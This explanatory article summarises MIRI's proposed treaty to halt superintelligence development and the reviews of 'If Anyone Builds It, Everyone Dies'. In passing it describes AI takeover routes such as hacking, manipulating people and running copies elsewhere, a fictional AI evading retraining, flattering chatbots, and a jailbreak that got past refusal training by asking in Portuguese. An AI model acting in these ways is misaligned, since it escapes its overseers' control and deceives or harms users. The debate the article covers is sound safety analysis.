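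Article V requires countries to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. This limit is twice the book's figure because, according to the annotations, 16 is probably still safe for some time. It fits the limits on training. At a realistic but optimistic speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

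Better algorithms would undermine this calculation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's later draft, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could train in 27 days a model that would previously have taken them two years.

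That is the main reason for the treaty's restrictions on research. Article VIII covers work on more efficient training methods, training spread over many small sites, new approaches to AI and better AI chips. The agency would decide what to monitor and what to ban. Under Article IX, its inspectors could interview researchers and keep track of where they live and work.

Article XII allows countries to use force, but except in an emergency they must first try measures such as sanctions and visa bans. They may then sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack its hardware, whether or not the offending country has signed. They must explain publicly what they are attacking and why, stop once the threat is gone, and not annex or permanently occupy territory. The agency's council reviews each attack. The *Time* essay included airstrikes but none of these procedures.

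A country can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence.

### The later draft

The November 2025 agreement keeps the main limits on training and chips but changes who is in charge. The treaty's fifteen-member council decides mostly by majority, with no veto for the great powers, whereas the agreement's council begins with only the United States and China, which must agree. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors from both countries must approve any training in the monitored range. Each country also checks the other with its own intelligence services, so neither has to rely on an international agency.

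Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to make an agreement first and then bring in everyone else.

Scher and colleagues expect this to happen in stages. First, the two governments would promise not to use AI for actions such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next, they would set up direct lines between officials and warn each other about major training runs. Binding limits would come later. The halt could last for decades, and one condition for ending it might be a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge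 the downsides, including lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead.

### Would governments agree, and could they check?

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will was lacking, and asked governments to build the ability to stop in case they later wanted to (openparliament.ca). In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo of Chinese statements, which it reads as a consistent willingness to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017, though that is far short of agreeing to a halt.

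In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would knowingly destroy itself. They concede that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to go ahead. Their argument therefore depends on leaders accepting something close to the book's certainty. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction should be enough, but that is much closer to the 5% at which Yudkowsky and Soares think some leaders might gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a coalition of stronger countries to put pressure on any leader who remains unconvinced.

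Some people suggest a joint international project to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* that alchemists can't turn lead into gold by working together, and that such a project would also need a ban everywhere else to give it time.

The largest sites are the easiest to check. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Even inside a mountain, 10,000 chips running on diesel generators would need roughly a tanker truck of fuel every day. According to the treaty's annotations, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so enforcing the limit of 16 chips would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

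At the speed given above, 100 hidden H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about four months. This would not necessarily be a disaster, because MIRI set the ban below the level at which it expected models built with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous. But every improvement in algorithms shrinks that margin, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could look for improvements in secret.

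The plan's focus on training also leaves a gap. In August 2025, MIRI thought existing models weren't good enough at AI research for their use to matter much. Once a model can do much of that research, inspectors have to monitor what people use it for as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive controls.

### War and state power

The most serious objection to enforcement is that it could start a war, possibly a nuclear one. A commenter on the *Time* essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that countries had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor, even when experts feared nuclear weapons would spread widely. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that clear warnings make miscalculation less likely, and that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even a war if the other side escalated. They cite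 the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

But a country able to build superintelligence might have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not. Article XII asks members not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a country that never signed the treaty hasn't agreed to that. Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that the danger of war is smaller than the danger of superintelligence. That comparison depends on how likely extinction is, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could accept their reasoning and still reject the treaty.

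Others fear that the plan would give governments too much power. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* that governments already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that the ban they propose would stop governments from building superintelligence too. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse the powers to centralise chips and track researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of it.

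The controls would also have to be more intrusive the later they start. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fairly light ones to work while training needs huge data centres, but think that in ten years, without a halt, a consumer laptop might be enough for serious AI development. Even with a halt, they don't think monitoring can last forever. They write that a delay of eighty years might be enough, and they hope to use that time partly to make humans smarter so that people can solve alignment.

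## Where do reviewers who fear AI disagree with If Anyone Builds It?

Some of the harshest reviews of *If Anyone Builds It* came from people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, puts the chance below 25% and guesses that MIRI puts it at 95% to 99%. The philosopher Will MacAskill put it at 1% to 10% when replying to Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends the book from MIRI's side.

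Several of these reviewers accept that people would lose to a hostile superintelligence. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, compares human plans to contain one to five-year-olds' plans for a cookie raid. The reviewers disagree with the book mainly about whether a superintelligence would be hostile, and whether people would get useful warnings first.

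### How sure can anyone be?

In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier says the book fails to show that extinction is certain. Replying to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book by MIRI alignment researcher Max Harms, she wrote that she would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high. In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or how the world will change before one exists. He notes that Yudkowsky once told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

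The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put numbers on this objection, which Harms quotes in another reply. There are five ways to avoid disaster, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

1. People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training gives the AI acceptable goals (70%).
3. Researchers find better alignment methods in time (70%).
4. AIs misbehave visibly, and people shut them down (60%).
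5. The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

A catastrophe needs all five to fail. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%, which Bentham's Bulldog still considers appallingly high.

Harms replies that this commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling probability. Splitting can also make an event look likely. If people have a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, they have a 63% chance of dying from it at some point in that century.

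Harms also doubts that the later probabilities account for the earlier failures. Under the third step, Bentham's Bulldog lists reinforcement learning as a reason for hope, but by then that kind of training has already failed. If the first method fails, alignment is probably hard, so the second method is more likely to fail too.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy and each of the two methods has a 95% chance of working. If alignment is hard, each has a 20% chance. Each method still has a 70% chance overall, but if the first fails, the second has only a 28% chance. The chance that both fail is therefore 21.5%, rather than the 9% it would be if their failures were independent.

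| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog's own figures | 2.6% |
| The two alignment methods tend to fail together, as above | 6.2% |
| The same, but AIs hide their aims, so the chance of a shutdown falls to 30% | 10.8% |
| The original figures, but early failures frighten people, so the chance of a shutdown rises to 80% | 1.3% |

Two of the five steps, never building superintelligence and stopping in time, don't contradict the book's thesis, because they are what Yudkowsky and Soares want. If people build it and nobody stops them, the chance that the other three steps all fail is 7.2% with the original figures and about 17% with the linked ones. Both are well below MIRI's 95%, which would require each of the three to have about a 98% chance of failing.

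Harms also defends the book by saying that it makes a claim about what will happen, but readers aren't expected to be 90% sure of it. He thinks a non-expert who becomes as pessimistic as the authors after reading one short book has made a mistake. The authors' pessimism, he says, comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. This defence is fair for an introductory book, but it means readers have to take much of the authors' confidence on trust.

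How confident people are also affects what they should do. MacAskill wants to try everything that might help a bit, including technical work, regulation and ways to slow AI down. He says he knows nobody who believes both that the risk is 10% and that only a worldwide halt can reduce it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI come close, since they think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. MacAskill worries that the book's message will make people give up. He recalls trying to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but who dismissed the field because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI.

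In an exchange printed with Bensinger's reply, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says that claims much weaker than the book's would be enough to settle most practical decisions. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares chose to emphasise a stronger claim and failed to justify it. Bensinger accepts that this can be criticised, but wants critics to say more loudly where they agree.

Alexander also considers low estimates hard to defend. He says a chain of assumptions can put the danger a century away, but it is difficult to build one that doesn't leave a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare in the next decade.

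### Would gradual progress give people more than one try?

Collier says most researchers in the field expect AI to improve but stay similar enough to today's systems that present work will be useful. If so, people will have several chances to find and fix mistakes. She points out that AI has spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once predicted it would spend almost none.

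MacAskill mainly objects that the book skips this period. He would first ask whether people can align or control a system slightly weaker than AGI, then whether people and that system together can align an AGI, and so on for more capable systems. Each generation could do a great deal of work on aligning the next. Kraus likewise sees no reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone.

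Alexander thinks the story of Sable assumes such a break. The technique that lets Sable improve by running on more chips looks to him like a plot device that conveniently justifies every point on which Yudkowsky and Soares differ from more moderate forecasters. He prefers the approach of AI 2027, a scenario he helped write, in which AI gradually becomes misaligned during a company's own testing and people give it control of the economy because that makes economic sense.

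Bensinger answers with an analogy to a general who receives only one new soldier a day. The slow pace doesn't rule out a coup, because the general eventually has enough soldiers, and tests done when he would have lost don't reliably show what he will do when he could win. Bensinger also compares slower progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

The analogy shows that small steps don't remove the dangerous moment, but it doesn't rule out learning something useful from years of watching the general. Bensinger accepts this and says MIRI considers present research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill then asks how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient, especially if researchers also have help from systems close to AGI.

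Bensinger expects one of four results from asking an AI for that help: it is as stumped as the researchers, it works against them, it is confidently wrong, or it visibly gets nowhere. On this view, an AI too weak to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably too weak to do the job. Kraus thinks this is too hasty, because near-future systems might be clever enough to have useful ideas and still well-behaved enough not to kill anyone. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* disputes the comparison with alchemy as well, guessing that safety research is about where AI research was between 2000 and 2010, with more than half of the basic ideas already fairly well known.

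Harms's supporters and Collier argued about Sable in the comments on his post. Collier had described Sable as waking up overnight with a new desire and ability to escape. One defender replied that, in the book, models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable is the first one clever enough to succeed. Collier made the best point in the exchange by answering that if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, it is hard to see why lessons from those models wouldn't help to contain it. The defender argued that safeguards often fail in new conditions. For example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users got round the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier pointed out that many other safeguards have worked.

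She also questions whether there is a single level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. The biologists she has asked doubt that an AI could design the book's weapons without many slow experiments. So there might be a long period when AIs are better than human experts but still can't defeat everyone, and what happens then would depend partly on what people do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly doubts that self-replicating machines could cover the Earth within days. He suspects there are practical bottlenecks that nobody has fully accounted for.

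Kraus adds that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI advancing while the rest of the world stays the same. In their scenario, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, there are no meaningful AI laws, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable.

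### Could training get close enough?

Kraus objects to the book's comparison of training with evolution because no engineer oversaw evolution, whereas AI developers can stop, check progress, add clever tests and change the method. Bentham's Bulldog argues that they can also train a model in many different settings and directly punish any attempt to gain power. No one was trying to make people want children in a world with contraceptives, but developers are trying to make AI behave well in new situations.

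Collier thinks language models give a further reason for hope, because they learn from human writing, which is full of human values. When chatbots have harmed people, she says, the reasons have been familiar ones, such as flattering users to keep them talking, which makes money. The book's example of strangeness is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up Roose's marriage in 2023. Developers later found ways to make that kind of hostility very rare, and by September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Collier objects that the book uses Sydney as evidence without mentioning this improvement, though she doesn't claim that the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

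Harms thinks today's models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much damage. He suggests that training may have taught them to value other things for their own sake, such as being polite, getting people to press the like button and saying "This is extraordinary." These go along with good behaviour in training, as sex went along with having children for our ancestors. He also doubts that developers can prepare a model for technologies nobody has invented. His example is a copy of a human mind, running on a computer, that edits itself until it wants only to do accounting. Almost nothing in a model's training shows how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms.

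He also argues, without relying on evolution, that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own approval, it would have learned to defend slavery. Bensinger adds that the book does discuss how evolution differs from engineering, and that its case doesn't rest on that one comparison.

MacAskill thinks today's models are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. Bensinger agrees that they behave well enough to keep their users, but says a superintelligence would need a different kind of alignment. He thinks an AI's goals don't need to be perfect, but they have to hold up as the AI finds new options.

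Bentham's Bulldog argues that if training naturally produced murderous goals, models would already be thinking about taking over when they reason in writing, and they aren't. Harms doesn't expect them to yet, because such thoughts wouldn't help a model score well in training. He expects the first thoughts of takeover to sound kind, perhaps a model reasoning that it should reach more people so that it can help them all. This is plausible, but it makes his view harder to test, since he can explain both the absence of sinister thoughts and the presence of benevolent ones.

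Reviewers also question whether a superintelligence would want anything beyond its task. The Argument's reviewer says most people who disagree with the book imagine a much better ChatGPT, which could help cure cancer without any long-term goals of its own. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue against this, though companies are trying to build more independent systems anyway. The newsletter Changing Lanes made a similar criticism in its *Book Review*, then added a note about later evidence against it. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When a good grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. This suggests that models may have preferences beyond their task, although here the preference was to spare someone.

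*Book Review*, in Shakeel Hashim's AI publication Transformer, asks why a superintelligence's indifference would lead to human extinction, given that people keep monkeys around. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect. That supports the idea that an indifferent superintelligence would be dangerous. But some people protect monkeys, so even weak concern for humans in a superintelligence might make a difference.

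### Where is the intelligence explosion?

In Yudkowsky's older writing, an AI improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses all of humanity, and its values change beyond recognition along the way. Collier was surprised that the book gives this rapid rise only two sentences in its introduction. She thinks the argument still needs it, because without it she can't see why disaster would be certain or why every attempt to prevent it would fail.

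She also notices that Yudkowsky's conclusion has stayed the same while his reasons have changed. In 2006 he assumed that engineers would design an AI's code by hand, and he expected its values to go wrong while it improved itself. Now he and Soares say an AI's values will go wrong because engineers grow it instead of designing it. If the old argument holds, the way people build the first systems hardly matters, and she can't see why the book spends a chapter on how they are built.

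Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on AI capabilities rising fast. Bensinger says the book spends little time on AI speeding up AI research because nobody can be sure it will happen and the danger doesn't require it. He thinks the story of Sable shows this, since Sable gets stuck at around human level and still takes over before it becomes a superintelligence. He says the authors based Sable's overnight run on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently done far better than earlier models on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

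Collier then agreed that she had been wrong to say the book's argument depends on the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, but maintained that it depends on "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. She thinks that without one, the argument might be plausible but not certain.

MacAskill, who is more optimistic than the authors, calls the acceleration of AI research the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10–20%. If getting from that point to superintelligence would take ten years at the present rate of progress, people would have two to three years to use AI for safety work at the rate he expects. They would have one year at ten times the present rate, and about five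 weeks at a hundred times.

The book's thesis may hold however quickly superintelligence arrives, but its advice is harder to assess without knowing the speed. The Argument's reviewer says governments can't wait for proof of danger if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but found that possibility the weakest part of the book's case. If the rise takes years, the case for acting in stages as evidence comes in is stronger.

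### The writing, and why some critics recommend the book

Reviewers disagreed about the prose almost as much as about the argument. Transformer's reviewer complained of "torturous sentence structures" and smugness, and thought five pages on nuclear reactors were too many when important terms went unexplained. The Argument's reviewer found the dialogues that open the chapters exasperating and the first chapters unusually badly written. That reviewer also had to reconstruct half of the argument, and disliked having to check the online supplement for missing steps.

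Other reviewers enjoyed the writing. Shlegeris liked it throughout. Aaronson calls the stories and parables one of the most charming features of Yudkowsky's style, and gives Soares much of the credit for smoothing its rough edges. Alexander quotes a parable in which gods compete by designing species. One god bets on apes with good brains and says they will walk on the moon, but the god of redwoods objects that nothing in an ape's body produces rocket fuel. Alexander thinks the book is better written than the usual case for AI danger, but that the Sable chapters read like needlessly dramatic science fiction.

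Several reviewers who disagree with the book's thesis still think it is worth reading. Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), says the first two parts are the best explanation of the risk for a general audience. He calls the last part "pretty bad" and would probably tell people to skip it, but he hopes more people read the book. According to Collier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also recommends it to general readers, though he is less certain than its authors. Aaronson thinks someone who accepts only a quarter of it should still conclude that governments need to be more cautious. The Argument's reviewer is unsure whether alignment is possible but agrees that no company should be building superintelligence.

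When Alexander was deciding which safety groups to fund, he asked MIRI what it had that better-connected organisations lacked, and it answered "moral clarity". He favours smaller steps, such as making AI companies more transparent. But he is reluctant to dismiss another unlikely project, because he once thought Yudkowsky was wasting time on a Harry Potter story that later drew many talented students into AI safety.

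Collier argues that the details matter even in a popular book, because different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and different laws. She doesn't think a book is welcome just because it draws attention to the danger. She recommends Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. They are long and their style can put people off, but she thinks they at least contain the real argument.

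## What do reviewers who reject the extinction claim say?

Outside the AI safety world, reviews of *If Anyone Builds It* ranged from respectful to contemptuous. The trade reviewers, who write mainly for booksellers and librarians, were among the warmest. Kirkus's reviewer found Yudkowsky and Soares persuasive about the size of the risk and the shortage of time but thought some scenarios "extreme or unrealistic", including the hope that world leaders would cooperate. Publishers Weekly's reviewer complained that the book gave few opposing views but called it a warning that "deserves to be reckoned with". Booklist made the book an Editors' Choice, and The New Yorker and The Guardian put it on their lists of the best books of 2025.

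Newspaper reviewers were less enthusiastic. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari (2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*) reminded readers of past prophecies of doom that failed, then told them to watch for their own motivated reasoning. The Washington Post's reviewer found the book more a polemic than a manual, with belaboured arguments and too many fables (excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*). Stephen Marche reviewed it for The New York Times with two other books, including *The AI Con* (Simanaitis, 2025, *A.I. Primers*). According to Gary Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the Times likened the book to Scientology.

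Some magazines were harsher still. Adam Becker, who has written a book attacking Silicon Valley's visions of the future, called his review in The Atlantic "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Dave Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, calls the review "scathing" and says the book deserved it. In The Spectator, James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, thought the book explained current models deftly but dismissed the rest as "third-rate sci-fi" and terrible geopolitics. The New Statesman's Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, wrote that Yudkowsky is not a serious person and that treating him as one does harm.

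### Is there evidence that superintelligence is coming?

James Ball says Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how AI would get from today's models to one that could kill everyone. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, calls their case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The book does say little about how superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it "will predictably be developed at some point" and concede that OpenAI's o1 was in some ways shallow compared with a twelve-year-old.

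Their thesis is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, so a lack of evidence that anyone will doesn't refute the thesis. But their demand for an immediate worldwide halt makes little sense unless superintelligence is reasonably likely in the coming decades.

MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing makes AI progress stop at the human level. Its best example is Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But unlike running a company or a war, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times.

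Scott Alexander (2026) gives a broader answer in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker, a psychologist and long-standing sceptic, objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. Alexander replies that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without special training in each. In 2022 the two had argued over models that failed to add one trophy to two. By October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human ability. This makes "no evidence" a much weaker objection than it was when the book came out, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

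Reason's reviewer also objects to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering. Google Maps predicts traffic but can't clear it, and an economist can understand a market without directing it. The reviewer argues that if intelligence includes steering, every intelligent system is an agent by definition, and the book has assumed what it needed to prove.

The reviewer is right that a system can predict without steering, but the argument requires only that some systems steer, and companies are building those. The reviewer also says the parts of an agent that set goals and plan are traditional software that engineers can interpret. In a typical modern agent, though, the language model itself chooses the next step, as o1 did when it started the broken server in its security test.

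### Can intelligence defeat physics?

In a passage Alexander quotes, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. This is a real constraint. For example, a new weapon might take human scientists ten years, with seven spent thinking and three spent waiting for cells to grow and tests to finish. A system that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the seven years to less than a month, but the project still takes about three years. To go faster, the system has to run tests side by side or find a design that needs fewer of them.

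Reason's reviewer adds that some systems are impossible to predict efficiently, however much computing power a planner has. Markets, societies and ecosystems react to whoever interferes with them, so a superintelligence trying to steer civilisation would face much the same uncertainty as human planners.

The usual reply is that power mostly comes from getting others to act, as it does for a dictator who commands armies without being stronger than anyone else. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* summarises Bostrom's list of how a system might gain this kind of power: break into software around the world, manipulate people, and make a great deal of money for itself or its human allies. Money can pay for laboratories and staff. Switching the machine off would be simple in principle, but by the time it was dangerous, it might be earning its owners a fortune and copies might be running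 elsewhere.

Uncertainty would also hamper the people trying to stop a superintelligence. To win, it would only have to plan better than its opponents, not predict every market movement. The physical objection does show that a takeover could take years, which matters a lot if people notice it and can still respond.

### Could it kill everybody?

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a narrower objection. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and warned on X that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over or will try to any time soon. He doesn't think they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will be eventually. Even if superintelligent machines were trying to take over, he says,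 someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human.

Marcus calls *If Anyone Builds It* the best attempt he has seen at an explanation, and praises it as entertaining science fiction and a call to take AI risk seriously. But he finds its account of how extinction would happen weak and unconvincing. He thinks people who predict doom underrate humanity and know nothing about how war works. His view has been fairly steady. His advice about the book in 2025 was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss," and The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reported much the same opinion in 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out.

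He is right that causing human extinction is much harder than defeating humanity. People live on every continent, on islands and in submarines, and armies usually win wars without killing every civilian. A plague that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million alive.

The best answer is that the machines needn't kill everyone during a war, because once people have lost control for good, there is no time limit. In the story of Sable, the heat from its factories would kill the survivors even if killing them wasn't its goal. This meets Marcus's demand for a mechanism, but it assumes that the machines would have a drive to expand without limit and wouldn't care at all about the survivors. In a *Book Review* for his site The Earthbound Report, Jeremy Williams writes that maximising consumption might be the default of American capitalism, but he doesn't see why a superintelligence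 would share that drive. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that almost any open-ended goal gives a superintelligence a use for more resources.

Marcus's case is strongest against extinction by 2030. It is much less reassuring about later dates, because he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually and doesn't say that people will know how to control it.

### Could superintelligence be benign, or even necessary?

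Two scientists go further and argue that superintelligence may be benign, or that humanity may need it. They are Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, and Preston Estep, a geneticist who reviewed the book in the journal *SuperIntelligence* in 2025. Goertzel has long held that an AGI's values will depend on how people build it and what work they give it. He therefore thinks an AGI that many people control and use for teaching or caring for patients has a good chance of being benign.

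Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that an AI's upbringing matters and still doubt that it will work. Goertzel's hope depends on how close training gets to the intended goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the book's friendlier critics on the same question.

The argument from need, by contrast, could hold even if superintelligence is dangerous. People face other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, and a helpful superintelligence might prevent them. Suppose, for illustration, that those disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting eighty years, the delay Yudkowsky and Soares say might be enough, would then carry a risk of about 7.7%. Suppose also that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone if people build it now and a 1% chance after the delay.

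| Choice | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Build it now | 10% |
| Wait, with a yearly risk of 0.1% from other disasters | 8.6% |
| Wait, with a yearly risk of 0.2% | 15.7% |

These figures assume that a safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers at once. On that assumption, someone who puts the risk from AI near 10% could reasonably choose either to go ahead or to wait. Anyone who puts it near MIRI's 95% would wait in both cases. The argument from need therefore won't persuade the authors unless it first lowers their estimate.

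### Can anyone test the claim?

Hours after Marcus's post, Josh Marshall wrote in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* (Talking Points Memo) that nobody has a framework for assigning probabilities to extinction. He compares AI researchers who exchange such estimates to start-up founders pitching fantastical profits to investors, but he also criticises people on the left who dismiss the warnings as a marketing trick.

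Other fears of total catastrophe have been easier to check. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists wondered whether the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, describes the reaction they worried about, in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse into magnesium and release energy, spreading the fire if enough other nuclei fuse as a result. The physicists couldn't safely test this, but they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that there was a good margin of safety. Nobody has equations like that for a superintelligence's goals, which counts equally against Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty and against anyone who is sure the danger is negligible.

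The forecast in *If Anyone Builds It* is even harder to refute because it gives no date, so no year without a superintelligence can prove it wrong. By contrast, the scenario AI 2027, which Pinker (2026) quotes with disbelief in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, has the AI kill nearly everyone in mid-2030, so readers can say by the end of that year whether it happened.

Some premises of the extinction argument can be tested on weaker systems, such as whether training produces goals that nobody intended. The transcript-grading experiments that Changing Lanes added to its *Book Review* bear on this, and the reviewer called their result "a gesture toward" a goal. Getting from such results to extinction is difficult. Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* compares the dispute to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. One side sees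 an ordinary technology that society will adapt to, and the other sees the start of a catastrophe.

### Science fiction, religion and the authors themselves

Watkins devotes most of his review to Yudkowsky's life. He covers Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, early money from the investor Peter Thiel, and the death of Yudkowsky's nineteen-year-old brother in 2004, after which Yudkowsky wrote that no sentient being deserves death. Watkins concludes that Yudkowsky was always really writing "about and against death" rather than about AI. Borrowing from the critic Frank Kermode, he suggests that people invent apocalypses because they want history to have an ending, as a story does.

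Others make a more general comparison with religion. Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, first published in The Economist, compares the split between AI's enthusiasts and doomsayers to a religious schism. An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats AI doom as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" that is more interesting as psychology than as a guide to policy.

This may explain why the belief attracts people, but someone can believe a true thing for bad reasons. Hinton and Bengio came to fear extinction after careers spent building neural networks, and their lives have been very different from Yudkowsky's. Watkins also describes Sable as becoming conscious, which the book's argument doesn't require. The reviewer for the magazine Arc handles the matter better, strongly disagreeing with the authors' hope that people will re-engineer themselves into something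 more intelligent, and saying they play it down in the book, but still thinking it would be a mistake to dismiss the authors.

Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is a fairer target. Shariatmadari notes that he once predicted nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This matters to readers who can't judge the technical argument and have to decide how far to trust the authors' confidence, though it has no bearing on whether training gives an AI the wrong goals. Shariatmadari's conclusion that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right" is about right.

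### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

The last group of critics worries about the book's effect on public debate. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, that the industry has set the terms of discussion by presenting AI as a work of genius so powerful that only its makers can understand the danger. Religion News Service quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who suspect that some signers of public warnings want to attract investment: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Becker makes a similar point in The Atlantic.

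This is hard to believe as an account of Yudkowsky and Soares's motives, since the treaty they propose would close much of the industry. Marcus doesn't think the fear is fake either. He says there is good reason to believe that people at some of the companies are sincerely afraid, and he finds it terrifying that they carry on anyway. He objects to such talk because he believes a decade of it has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, as investors who hear that a technology might end the world put in billions more.

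The early history partly supports him. Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first big funder, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. It is harder to show that the warnings still bring in money, because investors can also see the companies' revenue growing.

Marcus also says that AI is already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse. Williams similarly complains that annihilation works as a "trump card" in an already polarised debate. Concerns about present harm and extinction share some evidence, since the flattering chatbots that MIRI cites as a sign of misalignment also hurt people now. Rules requiring companies to report such cases would help with both. But a limit on advanced chips does nothing for someone an existing chatbot has harmed. How much attention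 extinction deserves depends on how likely it is, so calling it a distraction can't replace an argument about the danger itself.

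## How was If Anyone Builds It promoted, and how well did it sell?

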